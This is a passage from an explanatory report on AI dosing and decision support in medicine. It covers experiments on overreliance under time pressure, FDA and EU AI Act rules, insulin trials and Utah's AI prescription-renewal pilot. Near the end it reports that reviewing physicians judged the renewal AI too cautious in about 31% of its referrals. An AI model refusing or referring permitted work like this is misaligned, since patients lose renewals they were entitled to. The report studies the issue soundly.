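Swaroop and colleagues expected time pressure to increase overreliance on AI-before. In the first experiment, overreliance rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, which could be due to chance. Each participant worked both with and without timers. Once people had learned to hurry, they kept hurrying after the timers disappeared, so the shifts without timers were no longer a fair comparison.

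In the second experiment, 316 new participants each worked for a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them.

| Condition | Accuracy, no timers | Seconds per case | Overreliance | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per case | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |
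| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.44 |

This time, overreliance on AI-before rose from 0.41 without timers to 0.59 with them, a statistically significant increase equivalent to accepting about seven more bad recommendations per 100 cases. With timers, people also overrelied significantly more on AI-before than on AI-after. Without timers, the two AI conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance, so a developer who tested them only on unhurried people would have had little reason to prefer either.

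Swaroop and colleagues conclude that AI-before offers the better trade-off under time pressure, because it is faster and about as accurate. That follows only if every error is equally bad, which is rarely true of dosing errors.

The same table contains a strong argument for giving hurried people an AI. Timers cut accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51 among people working alone, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 among those with AI-before. Hurried people with the AI did far better than those without it, even though they accepted more than half of the bad recommendations. The argument depends on the AI being considerably better than a hurried person, which nobody has established for a system that recommends vasopressor doses.

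### People who overrely and people who don't

The researchers divided participants into an "overrelier" half and a "not-overrelier" half. They chose the equal split themselves, so it doesn't show that there are two kinds of people. Participants did tend to stay in the same half, so someone who overrelied during the first ten minutes was likely to do so during the last ten, with or without timers.

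The less reliant half did better with the AI than people alone or the AI alone, while the more reliant half did not reliably beat the AI. This is partly true by definition, because accepting bad recommendations lowers accuracy. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the last ten, so the sorting doesn't fully explain it.

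The split may help determine when to make people decide first. On hard puzzles under time pressure, AI-after raised the more reliant group's accuracy from 55% to 70%. The other group was about as accurate with AI-before as with AI-after, and faster. Software could in principle track how a clinician responds to advice and slow down only those who accept too much of it. In a hospital, though, this would first require a way to identify bad recommendations, which the researchers could do because they had written the rules.

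Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would rely too much on the AI. The published correlations are hard to interpret because several do not match their p-values. For instance, a correlation of 0.35 among 138 people should be clearly statistically significant, but the paper gives a p-value of 0.051.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Swaroop and colleagues attribute the effect of time pressure to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, so people in a hurry stop sooner. The first answer is the AI's in AI-before and the person's own in AI-after.

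If this is right, people who decide before seeing advice should be less influenced by it, whether it is good or bad. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with lay people whose results fit this idea. Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues had people decide first, and those with more time were more likely to switch from their own answer to the AI's. In both experiments, hurried people stayed closer to whichever answer came first.

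The alien puzzles can't distinguish anchoring from the simpler explanation that hurried people copy the AI to save effort. Someone who starts with the AI's suggestion of tranquillisers, begins to doubt it and stops too early gives the same answer as someone who copies it without reading the rules. Asking for a dose would be more informative, because a doctor who adjusts too little would end up between the AI's dose and the one they would have chosen alone.

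Making people decide first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 lay people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. In two simpler designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.

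When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simpler designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simpler designs and 27% with the forcing designs. Without any AI, people found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first may work no better than a pause.

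Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 56% with the simpler designs and 57% with forcing. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with the simpler designs and 67% with forcing. Forcing appears to have protected people better against bad advice but reduced how much they benefited from good advice.

People also least liked the designs that protected them from the AI's errors. Those who rated a design higher for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

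The extra time may vary between decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and decided again. The second decision took about half as long when the suggestion matched their first decision as when it didn't. If a doctor has already chosen a dose, a matching recommendation should add little time. Most of the delay would come when the doses differ, which is when a second look is most useful.

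### Clinicians working against the clock

Deciding first is a good safeguard only if the first decision is reasonably good, and time pressure can make clinicians much worse at deciding alone. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered questions about clinical scenarios without AI help. They were right 73.2% of the time without a time limit and 49.6% of the time with one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes an experiment in which a time limit also made clinicians' diagnoses worse, but AI advice offset the decline. This agrees with the alien experiment. However, only three of the 45 studies in the review concerned prescribing drugs.

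The closest clinical test of anchoring involved estimating a number rather than choosing between medicines. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Such estimates help to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The specialists first worked without AI, then assessed the same images two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

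The AI reduced the specialists' average error, both with and without the countdown. But in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, a specialist moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold for DNA sequencing to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, a specialist moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

Unlike the second alien experiment, this study found no increase in overturned decisions under time pressure. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. One possible reason is that each specialist worked under both conditions, as in the first alien experiment, where hurried habits carried over to the work without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point to the small number of cases and note that pathologists usually feel pressure from a pile of samples, not from a countdown.

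Under time pressure, the overturned estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each group had only 19 estimates, which varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In their first report on these specialists, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), specialists who followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold gave its figure a weight of 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

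Across all estimates, reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, which was statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that ignores direction:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This variant can show reliance where there is none. Suppose a specialist estimates 30% alone. Two weeks later, the specialist sees the AI's figure of 50%, ignores it, and happens to estimate 35%. The formula gives 5 / (15 + 5), or 0.25. Even an estimate of 25%, which is further from the AI's figure, gives 5 / (25 + 5), or 0.17. If time pressure makes estimates less steady, reliance will appear to rise even if nobody pays more attention to the AI.

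In a regression analysis, the AI's figure also had more weight under time pressure, 0.48 instead of 0.41. But a specialist and a reasonably accurate AI looking at the same image will tend to agree anyway, so the regression doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers could have measured how much the specialists' answers change without the AI's influence by having them estimate some images a second time without it. The results are compatible with stronger anchoring under time pressure, but they are weaker evidence for it than the published p-value suggests.

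Time pressure can also increase reliance without making people accept more errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed the software most, and benefited most from it, when they had the least time. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, although the software made few errors.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested clinicians in conditions closer to an emergency. Thirty-five clinicians watched 12 short videos based on injured children treated at a US hospital, each with a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds. They had to decide no later than 30 seconds after the report ended whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a display collected the important findings during the report. In others, it also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately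 wrong.

Because the recommendation came last, many clinicians had already decided when it appeared. In 134 of 408 decisions, they had already moved on to the next patient. Clinicians changed only two of the 31 correct answers they had given before seeing a wrong recommendation to match it. When they had not yet answered, they followed the wrong recommendation in six of 12 decisions. Those 12 were probably harder cases, so the comparison exaggerates how much answering first protected clinicians from wrong recommendations, but the alien experiment found an effect in the same direction.

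The clinicians also often failed to follow correct recommendations. When they had answered wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched to the right answer in 15 decisions and kept the wrong one in 51. Deciding before seeing the recommendation preserved their mistakes as well as their correct answers, much as Cao and colleagues' results would predict.

Clinicians made more correct decisions with the recommendations than without AI, but some of that advantage existed before the recommendations appeared. Among answers that clinicians settled on during the spoken report, 64% were correct in cases where a recommendation would follow, compared with 55% in cases with only the display of findings. The two screens were the same at that point, so chance or differences between the cases must account for some of the benefit.

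*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70 US physicians diagnosed cases better when they could consult a customised version of GPT-4 from the start or only after giving their own answer. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, which was statistically significant. They also spent 57 seconds less per case, out of about 11 minutes, though this too could be chance.

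This appears to contradict the case for deciding first, but the researchers had not planted any errors, and the AI alone scored higher than physicians did without it. An early answer from such an AI is usually a good anchor. Physicians also had an hour for up to six cases and were told to put quality before quantity, so the trial provides little evidence about emergencies.

Physicians in the study who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot conversation. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in the transcripts it did not always appear to do so. A doctor who types "I plan to give 60 mg" and then requests a second opinion may therefore get one that is biased towards 60 mg. Software that records the doctor's dose without passing it to the model would avoid this.

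### Explanations under time pressure remain untested

None of these experiments shows whether an explanation helps a hurried person reject bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues showed an explanation with every recommendation, and they suggest that future studies test recommendations without one. The pathologists always saw example images and markings of the cells that the AI had detected. Mastrianni and colleagues varied what clinicians saw, but their display collected findings about the patient and gave no reasons for a recommendation. On its own, the display did not significantly improve decisions.

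The results for deciding first are more useful for dosing, but deciding first may give weaker or stronger protection than it did in the puzzles. A doctor choosing a noradrenaline rate has no rules on the screen to check it against, but has training and can examine the patient. In the simulated ward, doctors who settled on their own dose first stopped most of the extreme doses, but they had no time limit.

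An explanation for urgent use would also have to be much shorter than most that researchers have tested. In the antibiotics experiment, reading an explanation took about 37 seconds, almost as long as the 39 seconds that hurried participants with AI-before spent on an entire alien. The US rule on independent review also depends on the clinician having time to examine the basis of a recommendation, and it excludes urgent decisions. A clinician could quickly check a single timed reading, such as "blood pressure 48, two minutes ago", against the monitor.

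## The US rule on independent review and its exclusion of urgent decisions

In the United States, whether decision software is legally a medical device can depend on how much time clinicians have to check its recommendations. In 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the definition of a device, on the condition that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, holds that software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition.

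### The four criteria

The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. A guidance document for developers, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), divides the section into four criteria. Software must meet all of them to fall outside the definition of a device:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
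2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, the intention being that they do not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

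The first two criteria are about data. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum.

FDA interprets the third criterion to mean that software should offer the clinician options without directing their judgement. Software that lists treatments, even in ranked order, can meet this criterion, but software that gives a single specific treatment meets it only under an exception that FDA added in 2026.

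The fourth criterion, on independent review, makes explanation a legal condition for excluding software from the definition of a device. A developer doesn't have to apply for the exclusion because it is part of that definition. The developer judges for itself whether clinicians can review the software's recommendations, and FDA may never look at the explanation.

### What FDA wants the clinician to see

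FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information, in the software or in its labelling. The table gives invented examples for a program that recommends vancomycin doses.

| What FDA recommends showing | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients | For hospital pharmacists dosing adults who are not on dialysis |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have | A vancomycin level, with the exact time of the blood sample |
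| A plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the method, including the data and study results | The type of model, the patients behind it, and its average error in a separate group of patients |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data | No creatinine result since yesterday |

The information FDA recommends goes well beyond the lists of influential factors in most of the experiments. It includes both the validation evidence that Ghassemi and colleagues wanted clinicians to rely on and the patient-specific information that Cinà and colleagues defended. FDA also recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

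The facts about the patient may be the most useful part. In one of FDA's examples, software for patients with chronic lung disease shows the date of each measurement it used. If the language model in the enoxaparin example had shown the date of the creatinine measurement, the doctor would have had a good chance of noticing that the value was out of date.

The guidance is less helpful on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the reasons a model writes are the ones behind its answer. At a March 2026 town hall for industry, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. Neither the official nor the guidance specified how a developer would show that an explanation is faithful.

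None of these recommendations is binding. A developer can take another approach as long as the clinician can still review the basis of the dosing recommendation.

### What changed in 2026

FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter than the 2019 draft. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, it removed the exemption from various types of software that would have qualified under that draft. Industry objected, and the National Law Review reports that the CDS Coalition petitioned FDA in February 2023 to rescind the guidance.

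The 2026 version relaxes the rule on single recommendations. In 2022, FDA in effect required a list of options even when a clinician had only one sensible choice. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device, so a developer relies on FDA's stated intention rather than a change in the law.

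FDA's examples of this leniency include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often choose between several antibiotics, so FDA may intend to apply the condition loosely. None of the examples mentions a dose. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Taken literally, the condition would exclude most dosing recommendations, because a slightly higher or lower dose is usually appropriate too.

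The other main change is that in 2026 FDA moved its exclusion of software for time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Critics had objected to the 2022 placement because the legal wording of the third criterion doesn't mention time. The first 2026 version, issued on 6 January, still mentioned urgency under the third criterion, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. FDA deleted the mention in a corrected version on 29 January. The exclusion now has a more convincing legal basis, but as Covington notes, FDA's overall approach to urgent software has not changed.

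### Why urgent software does not qualify

FDA argues that when a decision is critical and time-sensitive, the clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the recommendation. Even a good explanation doesn't enable review if the clinician has no time to read it.

FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, because people have too little time to consider other information. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. FDA's only citation for this is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M.L. Cummings. More recent evidence is mixed. Swaroop and colleagues found more overreliance under time pressure in one of their two experiments, while the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study did not abandon correct decisions more often under a countdown.

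Software that fails a criterion is a device. Hospitals can still use it in emergencies once the developer meets the requirements for devices, which can include getting FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In effect, FDA's review of the system replaces the review of the recommendation that the clinician can't do at the bedside.

The table shows four of the guidance's many examples that involve drugs or fluids:

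| Software | Can it avoid device regulation? | FDA's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids | Yes, if clinicians can review the basis | It offers options to a professional |
| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, glucose and planned activity, for the patient to use | No | The user is not a professional, and the decision is time-critical |
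| Assesses the likelihood of digoxin toxicity and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk | No | It gives a specific output, and the decision is time-critical |
| Ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies | No | Clinicians can't review the basis |

The fluids example doesn't include an amount or a rate, so it gives little guidance on dosing. The insulin calculator would be a device even if patients had time to check it, because the exclusion covers only software for health care professionals. FDA's second objection suggests that a similar calculator for nurses giving insulin before meals might not qualify for the exclusion either.

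FDA is more lenient with software that flags low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin. This software can avoid device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its flags. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor also checked potassium in the 1970s. The flag alerts the doctor to a risk before treatment starts and leaves the decision open, while the toxicity software points to a specific treatment for someone who may already be in danger.

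The depression software doesn't enable independent review, even though its use isn't urgent and FDA assumes that clinicians have enough time and training to assess the studies. The software doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings from the drugs' labels. In another of FDA's examples, cancer software that ranks drugs in much the same way does enable review, because it provides all of these and a short summary of each study's strength.

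### How a sepsis dosing system would fare

FDA's examples of devices include a sepsis alarm but no system that recommends doses for treating sepsis. The analysis below is therefore an interpretation of how the criteria apply to software like the AI Clinician, not FDA's position.

FDA generally doesn't count vital signs from separate clinical encounters as a pattern, but it does count hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen. A dosing system that analysed a stream of readings from the bedside monitor would probably be a device for that reason alone, while one that used a single blood pressure reading and the latest laboratory results might not be.

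The AI Clinician recommends a specific treatment, one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor, rather than a list of options. The leniency for single recommendations would be hard to claim, because patients with sepsis often have several reasonable treatments, and the system may score them almost equally.

A developer could solve this by showing several treatments ranked by Q-value. That would fit FDA's preference for lists, but it might not improve treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, physicians who saw several options did barely better than physicians without AI.

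Independent review is the larger obstacle. FDA considers a sepsis alarm time-critical, so it would very probably consider vasopressor dosing for a patient in shock time-critical too. A developer might argue that adjusting a stable patient's dose over the next four hours leaves plenty of time for review. That argument has some chance, because FDA officials said at the town hall that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

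Even when a decision is not urgent, clinicians might not be able to review the AI Clinician's recommendation. The FDA recommends that software base its recommendations on information that clinicians can understand independently. A doctor knows what a high lactate means, but not what it means to belong to one of 750 groups that an algorithm created. Sivaraman and colleagues' SHAP chart would not solve this, because it explains the group and not the dose. A more helpful display would show how many past patients in the group received each treatment and how many survived, and would warn that sicker patients may have received higher doses.

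A vancomycin program has a better chance of avoiding device regulation. Most of the Mayo Clinic pharmacists took up to ten minutes to set a dose for a new patient, which is long enough to check a recommended dose. If the program showed two or three doses with the predicted drug levels for each, it would resemble the lists that FDA accepts and give the pharmacists a comparison some had asked for. However, FDA counts a series of results for troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) over 24 hours as a pattern, and might treat repeated vancomycin levels the same way.

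### Whether anyone does the review

The law requires that the software be intended to enable review, but it does not require evidence that clinicians carry out the review or that they catch errors when they do. FDA says some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but at the town hall an official had no specific recommendations on what such testing should show.

Software could therefore qualify even if almost nobody reads its explanations. In Bolton and colleagues' antibiotics experiment, clinicians rarely clicked on the explanations. Putting details behind a link is compatible with the guidance, which recommends showing the most important information first to avoid overload. This is sensible design, but few clinicians may then see the information that satisfies the rule.

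Suppose the software in the depression example bases its ranking on 20 studies. If it provided the full reports, the best-matching studies and the drug warnings, it would presumably enable review. But a psychiatrist who spent three minutes on each report would need an hour, which hardly anyone would spend on one prescription. A warning next to venlafaxine that it is a poor choice for a patient with heart disease would take seconds to read and might prevent more bad prescriptions than all 20 reports.

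A stricter rule could require developers to test clinicians with a mix of safe and unsafe dose recommendations, as Festor and colleagues did, and to report how many of each the clinicians accept. This seems a reasonable condition for excluding software that can recommend a fatal dose from device regulation. It would be excessive for software that only warns that two drugs interact, but the same exclusion covers both kinds of software.

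There is still a good case for the current rule. Regulating every guideline lookup and allergy warning as a medical device would cost a lot and protect few patients. Developers can control what they disclose, but whether clinicians read it depends on staffing, training and time of day. Even an explanation that most clinicians ignore can help a hospital's pharmacists investigate a bad dose or decide whether to buy the software.

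The exclusion of urgent decisions can also be defended despite the weak evidence on automation bias, because no experiment has shown that an explanation helps a hurried clinician reject a bad dose. Until one does, it is reasonable to want someone other than that clinician to check the system. How much FDA's review protects patients depends on the evidence the agency demands. If a developer of a learned dosing system offered only estimates from old hospital records, FDA's reviewers would have the same reasons for doubt as the AI Clinician's critics.

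### How urgent is "time-critical"?

FDA has not defined "time-critical," as both Covington and the National Law Review complain, and its examples don't make the meaning clear. FDA considers a prediction of cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours time-critical, but an official said at the town hall that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the review criterion. FDA also counts software as time-critical if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate, but software that recommends intravenous fluids from daily blood tests apparently doesn't have to be classed that way.

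FDA's reasoning suggests a clearer test, which is whether the clinician has time to review the explanation before the decision must be made. An explanation that takes 37 seconds to review would be short enough for a vancomycin dose but too long for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Under this test, a developer could also qualify for the exclusion by making the explanation quicker to check. If FDA instead labels the whole decision time-critical, a better explanation won't help the developer qualify.

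Critics also doubt that the law lets FDA exclude urgent decisions, since section 520(o)(1)(E) doesn't mention urgency. FDA can reply that enabling a review means little if clinicians have no time for it. Another part of the same law complicates the argument by letting the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. One factor in that finding is whether clinicians have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of a recommendation.

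This shows that Congress cared about more than whether the information exists somewhere. But the secretary must publish the evidence for such a finding and allow at least 30 days for public comment. A developer could argue that Congress wanted FDA to deal with urgency through that procedure rather than through a guidance document.

The exclusion could also delay software where it would help most. Hurried people in the second alien experiment did far better with the AI than without it. If an urgent dosing system helped hurried doctors as much, patients would go without that benefit while its developer went through FDA's process. But nobody can know how good the system is without the kind of evidence that the process is meant to examine.

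### The European approach

In the US, a good explanation can help keep software out of device regulation. Under the European Union's AI Act, software already regulated as a medical device will also have to meet requirements for transparency and human oversight.

The Act places these duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most medical devices that use AI are high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess them. Devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may not be high-risk.

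The European Commission's *Article 13* says that a system must be transparent enough for "deployers", such as hospitals, to understand its outputs and use them appropriately, and that it must come with clear instructions. These requirements resemble FDA's recommendations, but they will be mandatory, whereas following FDA's recommendations is a way to avoid regulation.

The duty in the European Commission's *Article 14* relates more directly to the clinician's decision. The system's provider must enable the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act adjusts oversight to the risk and the setting, but it has no general exception for urgent decisions. A doctor treating septic shock should therefore have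 a previously assessed system and an output they can interpret.

Awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though all the physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The alien experiments support their point about design and context. Time pressure was part of the context, and a design that showed the AI's recommendation only after people had decided reduced overreliance under that pressure.

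Neither article applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law now in force according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed many of the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI in products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028. The duties could shrink before then, because the European Commission can limit those that overlap with device law. In December 2025 it also proposed a revision under which the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

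The Act also includes a right to an explanation, but not for clinicians. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers only systems on a separate list of uses, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. A patient whose doctor followed a bad dosing recommendation could not use this right if the software was high-risk only because it was a medical device.

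## Insulin doses and prescription renewals: doctors' approval with real patients

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases, old records or a mannequin, so no patient received the dose that the clinician chose. Insulin is well suited to trials with patients because a glucose reading shows within hours whether a dose was roughly right. In Utah, an AI system has been renewing prescriptions for the public since January 2026, with doctors checking its decisions.

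### Insulin trials

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang et al., 2023) describes a system that proposes insulin doses for hospital patients. It learned by trying doses on a computer model of how patients' glucose responds. In tests, its doses had an average error of 1.18 units, and it did better than junior and intermediate-level physicians. The researchers then used it to treat 16 patients, whose mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L without any severe low-glucose episodes. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose would probably have fallen somewhat under ordinary hospital care too.

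Two randomised trials provide better evidence. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a 2025 trial in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, found that glucose control with the software was not worse than with treatment by senior endocrinologists by more than a margin fixed in advance. The software did not increase the risk of adverse events.

The other trial, by Nimri and colleagues in 2020, compared how well software and physicians adjusted insulin doses for young people with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports 108 participants aged 10 to 21, while *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports that 122 were randomised. Both reviews report that the software kept glucose in the target range about as well as the physicians did over six months. The first adds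 that fewer severe adverse events occurred with the software, and that the developers did not fully disclose the algorithm. Without full disclosure, outsiders could not check whether an explanation of the software's doses was faithful to the algorithm.

None of these trials compared explained doses with unexplained ones. Wang and colleagues treated a single group, and the randomised trials compared software with physicians. The closest comparison is still by He and colleagues, who found no statistically significant gain from adding an explanation.

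Good glucose results also can't show whether a clinician's approval protects patients. Suppose software proposes 100 doses, ten of them far too high, and clinicians correct all ten. The patients do well, but they would also do well if all 100 doses were safe and clinicians approved them without looking. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to publish each proposed dose alongside the dose the patient received, with the reason for any change.

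One trial that did record acceptance involved patients adjusting their own insulin. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes how Unsworth and colleagues gave adults with type 1 diabetes an AI dose calculator and an ordinary one for 12 weeks each. The patients accepted 78.7% of the AI's meal doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and they made larger cuts to the AI's doses. Glucose control was no better with the AI. The review suggests that low trust may have limited the AI's benefit. But the patients may also have been right to cut those doses, and acceptance rates can't show whether they were.

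### How Utah's renewals work

Doctronic, a New York start-up, charges Utah residents $4 to have its AI renew a prescription for any of about 190 drugs. The state waived some of its rules to allow this. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

The dose still matters, because a renewal is in effect a recommendation to continue the old dose. If a patient's kidney function has worsened since the last visit, that dose may now be too high. The AI can't lower the dose, so it should refer the patient to a physician.

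The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic compares the photo with a national record of dispensed prescriptions and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, subject to physician review.

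The signed contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
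| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of referred cases |

In the third phase, no physician would look at most routine renewals. The prescriptions would still carry a physician's name, and the contract protects physicians from state discipline for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI authorised.

Published accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first phase as covering 250 prescriptions in each drug class, not 250 patients. The contract lists at least nine classes, which would mean at least 2,250 advance reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the contract requires them to check every case.

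*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare described the pilot as still in its first phase. The original contract ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the program but dropped two drugs from the list.

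### What the reviewing physician sees

Under the contract, reviewers assess whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history and checked properly for interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms and reasoned about them. They therefore examine the AI's interview as well as its conclusion. Many of the experiments in earlier sections gave participants less to examine.

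But the interview and the dispensing record leave out a lot. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what a full health record may add: recent creatinine and other blood results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, and hospital notes showing that a doctor stopped a drug or changed its dose. A reviewer who sees only what the AI collected could read all of it and still approve a dose too high for the patient's kidneys.

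The memorandum points out that ordinary renewals are often no better informed than the AI's. A covering doctor may renew a queue of prescriptions without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. This is a fair argument against holding the AI to a standard that doctors don't meet. The memorandum also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

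### The agreement figures

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they requested more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. When the AI referred a case on clinical grounds instead of renewing, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered the AI too cautious the rest of the time. Fierce Healthcare notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

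The 97% figure is the less informative of the two headline numbers because a second physician looked only at renewals that the first had not approved. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Reviewing some approved renewals a second time might have found mistakes that the first physician missed.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later data, which the radio station KUER published in October. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter at most, far below 72%, so the two percentages must count different things. Some requests may have ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because the drug was not on the list.

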